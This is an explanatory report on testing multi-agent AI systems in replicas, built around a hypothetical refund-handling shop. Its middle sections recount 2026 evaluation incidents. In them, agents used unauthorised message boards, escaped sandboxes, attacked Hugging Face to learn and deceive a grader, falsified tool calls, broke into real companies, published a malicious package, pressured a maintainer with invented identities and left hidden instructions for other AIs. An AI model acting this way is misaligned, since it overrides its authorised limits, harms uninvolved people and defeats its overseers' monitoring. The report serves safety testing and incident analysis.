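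*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to newer agents that can consult a stronger model, and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label for each failure. On SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, agents often ignored advice if they had not chosen when to receive it. They ignored advice much less often on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The shop should therefore label failures from its own replica, since failure counts from coding agents may not apply to its agents.

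The count also depends on how the agents communicate. An agent that never receives a message cannot ignore one, so a team that communicates little will score well on ignored messages regardless of its quality.

How many failures developers need to read depends on how finely they want to classify them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed trajectories into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed types. Samples of 50 revealed all the broad and narrower categories, but only 80.8% of the detailed types. Samples of 500 revealed 95.4% of the detailed types, and it took 2,000 to reach 99.2%. The types that took longest to appear included misread tool results and poor information sharing, which are rare but could be costly to the shop.

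### Finding the agent and the step

Labels describe what went wrong, but developers also need to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can identify that agent. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer research questions, often by searching the web.

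They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive when

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0.

When a run has several decisive errors, one rule is to attribute the failure to the earliest. This identifies a single error for each failure, but that error may not be the easiest to fix. Suppose the customer agent omits an order number and the payment agent guesses one instead of asking. Correcting either mistake would save the case. Under the rule, the failure is attributed to the customer agent, although teaching the payment agent to ask might prevent more failures.

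Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until a mistake was found, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The table averages the results over automatically generated and hand-built systems, and over tests in which the model was given the correct final answer and tests in which it was not.

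| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

No single method was best at both tasks. The best result for finding the step was less than three percentage points above random choice. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

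The task is hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be cases where experts would disagree. *MAESTRO* found that language-model judges disagreed about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

Automated attribution is more useful for totalling failures by agent than for identifying the agent responsible for a single failure. On the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. The shop could use these totals to decide which agent to examine first, then have a person read its logs.

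A replica also lets developers test more directly whether a suspected mistake caused a failure. They can restore the state just before that step, correct it and let the agents continue. They need to repeat this several times, with and without the correction, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

### One agent against a team

Comparing several agents with a single agent on the same tasks shows how much performance is lost by dividing the work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features to the same code. In one condition, a single agent writes both features. In the other, two agents each write one feature in separate containers and can coordinate only by sending messages. The grader then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features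 on the merged code.

The researchers confirmed with a joint solution that the two features are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change the code in conflicting ways, so the agents have to agree on a plan.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25% of the coding tasks, about half the rate of one agent working alone. Banning messages between the agents made no significant difference to success, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. The messages did reduce conflicting edits, which occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent opened with a plan and in 51.5% otherwise. But two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code because they never discussed what the code should do.

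Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes of failure. In 42%, one agent had clearly stated its plan, but the other acted as if the work would not happen. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26% the agents failed to share information or answer questions. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. The other agent had relied on the report because it could not see its partner's files.

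A harness that let the agents see each other's work or test the merged code before finishing might prevent many of these failures. Khatua and colleagues did not compare harnesses, so their result applies to isolated agents with a message channel, not to agent teams in general. The models they tested are also about a year old.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the fall may come from the extra work rather than poor coordination. If each agent added one feature to the task, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The observed rates are well below these, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

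Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, argues in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* that the main question is whether a team achieves more than one agent working longer on the same budget. This comparison is a useful first test for the shop, because if a single agent handles refunds just as well, the shop can avoid the handoffs.

### Delayed, lost and corrupted messages

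In fault injection, developers cause failures on purpose. To test a team of agents this way, they can route every message between the agents through a small program that delivers it normally, delays it, drops it, sends it twice or alters it. They should decide in advance how the agents should respond. If a message about a refund is dropped, for example, the sender should notice that no reply has come and send the request again, and the customer should still receive exactly one refund.

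If a system has 12 handoffs and developers test four kinds of fault at each, one fault at a time, they need 48 tests, or 480 if they repeat each test ten times. Delays deserve particular attention because Li found that even frontier models, working as single agents, often repeat an action while the original request is still on its way. A delayed handoff creates the same uncertainty for a team of agents.

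Developers can corrupt messages to test whether agents pass errors on. They could change €30 to €300 in the customer agent's request and record which agent, if any, notices before the payment. The refund cap would stop a €300 refund if the whole order cost €80, so they should also try smaller changes, such as €35.

### A simulated market

The shop's agents may also have to deal with other businesses' agents that have reasons to mislead them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a replica of a market with such agents. Assistant agents represent customers who want, for example, a Mexican meal from a restaurant with parking, and service agents represent the restaurants. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

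The researchers score each purchase by the customer's gain:

gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $20 on average, so its value is $40. A suitable $18 meal gives a gain of $22, while a $15 meal from a restaurant without the required parking gives a loss of $15.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of results rose from three to 100, the total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

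Agents also favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products. This is plausible, but their simulation did not test it, because its agents did not learn from earlier sales. The harm to customers is also uncertain. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical, and if the competing offers were also identical, customers lost nothing by taking the first one.

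Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models are now old, so the test method is more useful to the shop than the ranking of the models is.

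### A simulated society

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test at Emergence AI, placing ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations and live news and weather, and the agents had lasting memories and more than 120 tools. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could vote on new rules and on removing an agent. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

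The researchers ran five versions of the town that differed only in which models the agents used. The crime totals for Grok and Gemini in the table come from Fortune (2026) and Live Science.

| Agents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | 183 | Few proposals |
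| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | No votes |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most votes, heavily divided |

These results need cautious reading because the published figures come from one run of each version, although the company says it ran each several times and reports that the general pattern was consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a larger model than the others, so the table does not compare the developers' models at equal strength. The researchers describe the Claude town's government as strong, but its 98% approval rate falls in the range they associate with automatic approval.

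Agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, and this is the most relevant finding for testing. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety tests should examine the whole group of agents and its environment, not just each model. Their evidence for restraint in the mixed town is weaker. They suggest that crime levelled off because the behaviour had run its course or the agents had begun to restrain one another, but it may have stopped rising because most of the agents died.

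A survival game is very different from the shop. The refund agent doesn't have to earn energy and wouldn't have a tool for arson. It has a specific job, an employer who can stop it and customers who will complain. The count of 683 crimes is therefore almost no help in estimating how often a Gemini agent would misuse a payment tool. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that she sees the project as a way to explore what could happen, not as a forecast.

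The shop could still use the design. If its purchasing agent will negotiate with suppliers' agents, the developers could run the same tasks with copies of one model, then with a mixture of models, and look for changes over several weeks of simulated business. They should turn off live news and weather, as Emergence World allows, so they can repeat a run under the same conditions.

### Which failures need a full replica

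Small tests can find many coordination failures with few resources. Testers need a full replica to find failures that depend on the volume of work, the mix of agents or a long history.

| Failure | Smallest useful test | What only a full replica would add |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or misread handoff | Two agents and one message | Handoffs after long, confusing cases |
| Stale shared data | Two agents, one record and a forced pause | Other programs that change the same data |
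| Duplicated work | Two overlapping tasks and a check of the combined result | Heavy traffic that makes agents take each other's cases |
| Mutual waiting | Two agents and a time limit | Loops through several agents or a member of staff |
| Errors passed on | The whole chain with one planted error | Errors that arise naturally and cross several systems |
| Collusion | Two agents with a reason to collude | How often it occurs and whether it spreads |

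Collusion is the hardest coordination failure to test for because agents may have no obvious reason to attempt it and may use channels that the developers are not watching. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, for example, agents communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. A small test with an obvious incentive can show that two agents are able to collude, but the agents may recognise it as a test.

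Emergence World's method for finding deception could help here. A language model searches every message, plan and diary entry for suspicious claims, and the researchers count a claim only after checking it against the records. For instance, if an agent says it has no credits left, they look up its balance. The shop could likewise check what its agents tell one another about stock, refunds and approvals against the database.

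Small tests also find only the faults that developers thought to look for. Developers can easily reproduce the double sale of the lamp with two agents and a pause, but they have to suspect it first. A full replica with many simultaneous orders and a check on total stock could reveal the fault even if no one suspected it. The developers could then write a small test for it and run that test after every change to the agents.

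## Incidents in which tests reached real systems

In 2026, agents broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All three were measuring how well agents could hack. To see a model's full ability, they had switched off the filters that normally stop released models from carrying out attacks. The refund agent has a very different job, but the mistakes behind these incidents, such as an unchecked network connection or an impossible task, could occur in any replica.

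The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents forced their way out of a closed environment. Anthropic's agents found an internet connection that the testers believed was closed. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose.

### OpenAI's evaluation and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an evaluation with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own container, with no direct internet access and no contact with other agents. It let them install software from Artifactory, an internal package store.

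Containers separated the runs, but all the agents shared the store and could see traces of one another's activity there. The store also had flaws that nobody knew about. Agents began leaving messages in it, then used it to reach the internet. Any service that agents can reach is part of the boundary, even if its only purpose is to deliver software.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

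Impossible tasks were a major cause. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

The agents soon worked out the answers that OpenAI's grader expected. But they wrongly believed that it would also check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the evaluation was a poor measure of hacking ability even before any agent reached the internet.

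The messages also damaged the results because measures such as pass^k assume that attempts are independent. These agents shared their work, so one could pass by using another's discovery. Some gave up their own chance of success to run an experiment for the others, so a failure could be deliberate.

Resetting the containers would not have solved this, because the store kept what agents left in it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

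### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the people on call advised that the run could continue.

On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked a route it had found to administrator access, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. The incident response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were communicating, so they had fixed one flaw without addressing the cooperation that helped agents find others.

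Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and removed the package store from this research environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. The company also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

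In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with its production harness and system prompt. This supports testing an agent with the harness it will have in deployment. But developers also need to measure what a model can do without those protections, so the finding does not make the original test safe.

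METR's investigation has important limits. OpenAI set the dates of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Three researchers spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. The overall account is well supported, but METR warns of errors in the automated analysis.

The two reports also differ on how far graders can trust trajectories. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, mostly small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. They may be describing different records. Either way, developers should check trajectories against an independent source, such as network logs, because a trajectory can look complete and still be inaccurate.

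### An offline test that was online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents gained access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs. The runs used environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run such tests.

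Each agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the machines were online.

- **A shared name.** The fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
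- **A public package.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the PyPI registry, which it believed was simulated. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used to go further into its systems.
- **A search for alternatives.** An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

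The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how often an agent with an open connection attacks outsiders. Many of the other runs may have given the agent no reason to look beyond the simulation.

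All three incidents involved the unintended connection, but only the first involved a matching name. Anthropic's account does not show that other developers' incidents had the same cause. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but this does not establish what caused them. The reported break-ins by a Gemini model in May resemble Anthropic's incidents, but a different fault could have produced a similar outcome.

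Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check contractors' environments more rigorously.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. The sandbox contained the agents as intended, keeping them away from the institute's other systems. AISI let the agents use the open internet to download tools, but did not expect them to use it against real people.

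Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who reviews changes to the project, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves because the runs, like those at OpenAI, were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub,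 the site that hosts the project. AISI could not reset a public website, so it had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agents had left there.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The agents had no specific instruction against using the open internet or manipulating people. AISI had not thought one necessary for models with safety training.

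AISI is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It will also require a reason for granting internet access. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

### What the agents believed

The same break-in can mean different things depending on what the agent thought it was attacking.

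| The agent's belief | Example | What its conduct shows |
|---|---|---|
| The system is simulated | Mythos 5 publishes a package | Its abilities, and how carefully it checks its belief |
| The system is real but part of the exercise | Opus 4.7 continues its attack | How readily it assumes that it has permission |
| The system is real and outside the task | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Whether it will cross a limit that it understands |

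An agent that attacks what it believes is a simulation has not shown that it would knowingly harm a real company. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. This reading is reasonable, although Anthropic has an interest in it.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. Replicas such as Mirror Dimension use real addresses and their own certificates, so an agent cannot safely rely on such details to tell a test from the real world.

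If an agent is correctly 90% confident that each of ten targets is simulated, on average one of them will be real. When an action could harm outsiders, the agent should therefore stop or ask for clarification even if it is far from certain that the target is real.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but none of the runs stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Human security testers do work on real systems, but only with the owner's permission, and the agent had no evidence that the company had given it.

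The evidence against OpenAI's agents is stronger. METR found that many had recognised that the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) had earlier suggested, in July, that the models might not have regarded their conduct as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it. No agent tried to alert a human, though one refused and another persuaded a fellow agent not to email a dataset's owner because that would be social engineering.

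But these agents made their decisions as part of a group. One justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The 90% figure applies to a group under those conditions and doesn't measure how likely a single agent would be to attack Hugging Face.

AISI has not determined what its agents believed. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That suggests an attempt to deceive, but the agent may have thought the people were simulated too.

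Anthropic notes that only the newest of its three models stopped when it recognised a real target. This is encouraging but weak evidence of progress, because each model faced a different task and the newest broke into the company's application before stopping.

### The dispute over internet access

Testers have good reasons to allow internet access. A human attacker would have it, so an agent tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is. In AISI's closed networks, testers could not have seen an agent invent identities to pressure a stranger, because the agent had no strangers to contact. Anthropic argues for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against its risks.

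Closing an environment can also create problems. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet with information from online files, but it had no internet access. This made the task impossible, and the agent tried to get around the block.

However, the people whose systems a test can reach through an open connection have not agreed to take part. The open-source maintainer had to detect an attack from a government institute's test, and the security company lost credentials through a test it did not know about. Outsiders bear much of the risk of producing information for the testers, and disabling the model's usual safeguards increases that risk.

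A replica can reveal some of what an open test would. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others will use, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Testers therefore do not need real victims to find that kind of conduct. However, a simulation may miss how real people would respond, and an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

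On this evidence, testers should first try to reproduce the relevant websites and people in a closed replica. They should open a connection only for questions they cannot answer with the replica alone, and only to the destinations those questions require. For example, if an agent needs to download tools, that does not justify letting it create accounts or write to strangers.

### Remedies and their limits

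Testers can widen an agent's access in stages, starting with no connection, then adding stored copies of web pages, then a few approved services, and allowing live access only in exceptional cases. OpenAI now bars its high-risk runs from any direct or indirect route to the internet and allows stored content only where a task needs it. Its agents had no direct connection in July either, so each approved service needs its own protection, and developers should give each run a separate copy of the service where they can.

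Sending a request from inside the sandbox to a harmless outside address before each run would have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment. This check would probably not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store, and AISI already knew that its connection was open. OpenAI is therefore also developing automated tests in which its own models look for weaknesses in the boundary, though these tests cannot prove that no flaws remain.

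Testers should also look up every fictional company, website and email address before a run. An invented customer's address may belong to a real person, who would receive the refund agent's messages if its email tool accidentally sent real email. An address ending in ".example" is safe because nobody can register a domain with that ending, but it may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Testers can avoid both problems by registering an ordinary-looking domain for the test.

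Developers also need to check that the task can be completed by permitted means. A reference solution can confirm this, although finding one for a difficult hacking task may take a lot of work. Deployed agents will sometimes face impossible tasks, so developers should still test how agents respond to them, but they should do so deliberately and in a closed replica.

**Live monitoring.** Monitoring helps only if someone has the authority to stop a run and uses it. OpenAI's staff received a warning in June and let the evaluation continue. The company's new system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the most dangerous actions need to be blocked automatically.

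OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made this claim. The monitors also rely partly on agents' written reasoning, which may not always reveal a plan.

For every run, testers should record the prompt, model version, tool permissions, network rules and disabled safeguards. Anthropic had to search a huge number of transcripts partly because it did not know which environments were online. A record of the intended settings would not have helped, since it would have listed the machines as offline. Testers must therefore also record the results of checks on the actual settings, and store a copy of the record where the agent cannot alter it.

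Good records also make independent investigations easier. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and many of its transcripts were missing small parts. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether a developer's planned remedies address it. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover those questions. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so testers may have to decide whether to resume testing before they know the cause.

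**Notice to those affected.** Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations four days after its review began, but could not immediately reach one of them. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agent had approached. Testers should notify people as soon as they have credible evidence, without waiting for a full report, so that those people can replace stolen credentials and look for other damage. Notifying people afterwards cannot substitute for their consent, and testers cannot seek consent in advance from people the agent will choose during the run.

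## How much a set of tests covers

Test runs in a replica are only a sample of what could happen in deployment, however realistic the replica is. What developers can infer from these runs depends on how many there are, how much they differ and which situations the developers thought to include.

### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage is the fraction of items on a list that the tests include. Developers can make at least four such lists for one agent. Suppose the online shop writes 300 test conversations that include all 12 kinds of refund request it receives, but every service in the replica replies immediately. These tests cover every kind of refund request but no slow replies.

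| List | Example of an item | Items the tests include |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Return of one item from a larger order | 12 of 12 |
| Environment conditions (here, faults) | A payment reply that never arrives | 0 of 8 |
| Agent actions | Checking the payment ledger before a retry | 5 of 7 |
| Failure types | Paying a refund twice | 3 of 10 |

These tests cover every task but no faults. If the shop instead ran one simple return under all eight faults, it would cover every fault but only one of the 12 tasks. Calling either set "complete" would be misleading.

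Developers choose the tasks and faults in advance, but they have to run the tests to see which actions the agent chooses. They can then measure coverage of actions by counting the tool calls in the trajectories. In this example, the agent never checked the ledger because no payment failed, so the tests didn't measure how it reads a ledger.

Coverage of failure types also depends on the grader, since a test doesn't cover double refunds if nothing counts the refunds.

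All four fractions depend on lists that people wrote. Developers can add faults from replays and incident reports to these lists, but tests that cover everything on a list can still miss a failure that nobody put on it.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

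(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but the actual rate may be lower than 1%. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

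The upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate, after *n* runs with no detected failures, applies to deployment only if the test runs resemble deployment and the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). For example, if the grader catches 86% of faults, as SpecOps did, and detects none in 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%.

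To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 runs without a failure. These would cost about $216,000 at the roughly $72 per task that Claude Opus 4.8 cost on OSWorld 2.0. A pass^*k* score can't replace these runs, because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a pass^8 of about 92%.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million contains 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance that it contains none is

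(1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.90.

The sample therefore misses the failure about 90% of the time. Developers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, but it would happen about 100 times in a service that handles a billion conversations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same argument for agents. If more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

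Whether this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. A shop can easily tolerate overpaying €30 in one of every 10 million conversations, but not losing its payment records that often. Developers can save the costly methods below for failures they could not tolerate even once.

### Repeats of one scenario

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but ten runs of one scenario share the same request, data and faults. If the agent handles that scenario well, it will probably do so all ten times, so ten successes reveal little about how it handles other scenarios.

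Even rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of the 25 versions, though most changes were not this large.

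Testers still need to repeat each scenario to find occasional failures. Angell and colleagues took one answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, always using the most likely next word, and 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they instead drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

A common approximation for the number of independent runs in a set is

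*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *Kr* / [1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*],

where *K* is the number of scenarios, *r* is the number of runs of each, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose the shop runs 30 scenarios ten times each. If *ρ* is 0.5, its 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones, and a clean record gives a bound of about 5.5% instead of 1%. If every scenario either always passes or always fails, *ρ* is 1 and the 300 runs are worth only 30.

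The shop should therefore run 300 different scenarios once each to estimate the agent's overall failure rate. It needs to repeat a scenario to find out how consistently the agent handles it. In a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They demonstrated the statistical models with results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, so the value of the statistical models for long agent runs is less certain.

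### Combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when two conditions hold at once. For example, a lost payment reply might cause a double refund only when the customer returns part of an order, because the payment provider's cap on refunds blocks a second full refund. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each give 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations.

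There are far fewer pairs of values than full combinations. Two of the ten conditions can be chosen in 45 ways, and each choice has nine pairs of values, or 405 pairs in all. Each run includes 45 of them, one for each choice of two conditions, so covering every pair takes at least nine runs, and 15 well-chosen runs are enough. Testers call this method pairwise or combination testing.

A smaller example shows how the pairs overlap. Four conditions with three values each have 81 combinations and 54 pairs, and these nine runs include every pair exactly once:

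| Run | Payment reply | Customer | Items returned | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | Patient | One | Complete |
| 2 | Prompt | Confused | Several | No date |
| 3 | Prompt | Angry | All | No address |
| 4 | Late | Patient | Several | No address |
| 5 | Late | Confused | All | Complete |
| 6 | Late | Angry | One | No date |
| 7 | Lost | Patient | All | No date |
| 8 | Lost | Confused | One | No address |
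| 9 | Lost | Angry | Several | Complete |

Runs 8 and 9 would expose a double refund that needs only a lost reply and a partial return. They would miss one that also needs an angry customer demanding to know where the money is, because none of the nine runs combines all three. The nine runs include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. With ten conditions, 15 runs can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 such combinations.

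Pairwise tests also miss failures that depend on the order of events, unless the developers make order one of the conditions. They miss most failures that happen only occasionally, because a pair may appear in only one run. Developers can repeat the pairs that involve payments and test the most dangerous combinations of three conditions. The resulting tests are good for finding faults, but they don't estimate how often faults occur, because they give rare and common conditions similar weight.

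### Oversampling risky cases

To estimate how often failures occur without waiting for rare conditions, developers can test those conditions more often than they arise and then correct for the difference. Suppose payments time out in 0.5% of the shop's refunds. A random sample of 1,000 refunds would contain about five timeouts, which is too few to learn much from. The shop instead runs 500 tests with a timeout and 500 without. The agent pays twice in 50 of the tests with a timeout and in none of the others.

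Counting every run equally would give a failure rate of 5%. The corrected estimate is

estimate = (1 / *n*) Σ *h*<sub>i</sub> × *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is how often its situation occurs in deployment, and *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is how often it occurs in the tests. Each timeout has a weight of 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, so the estimate is 50 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.05%, or one refund in 2,000.

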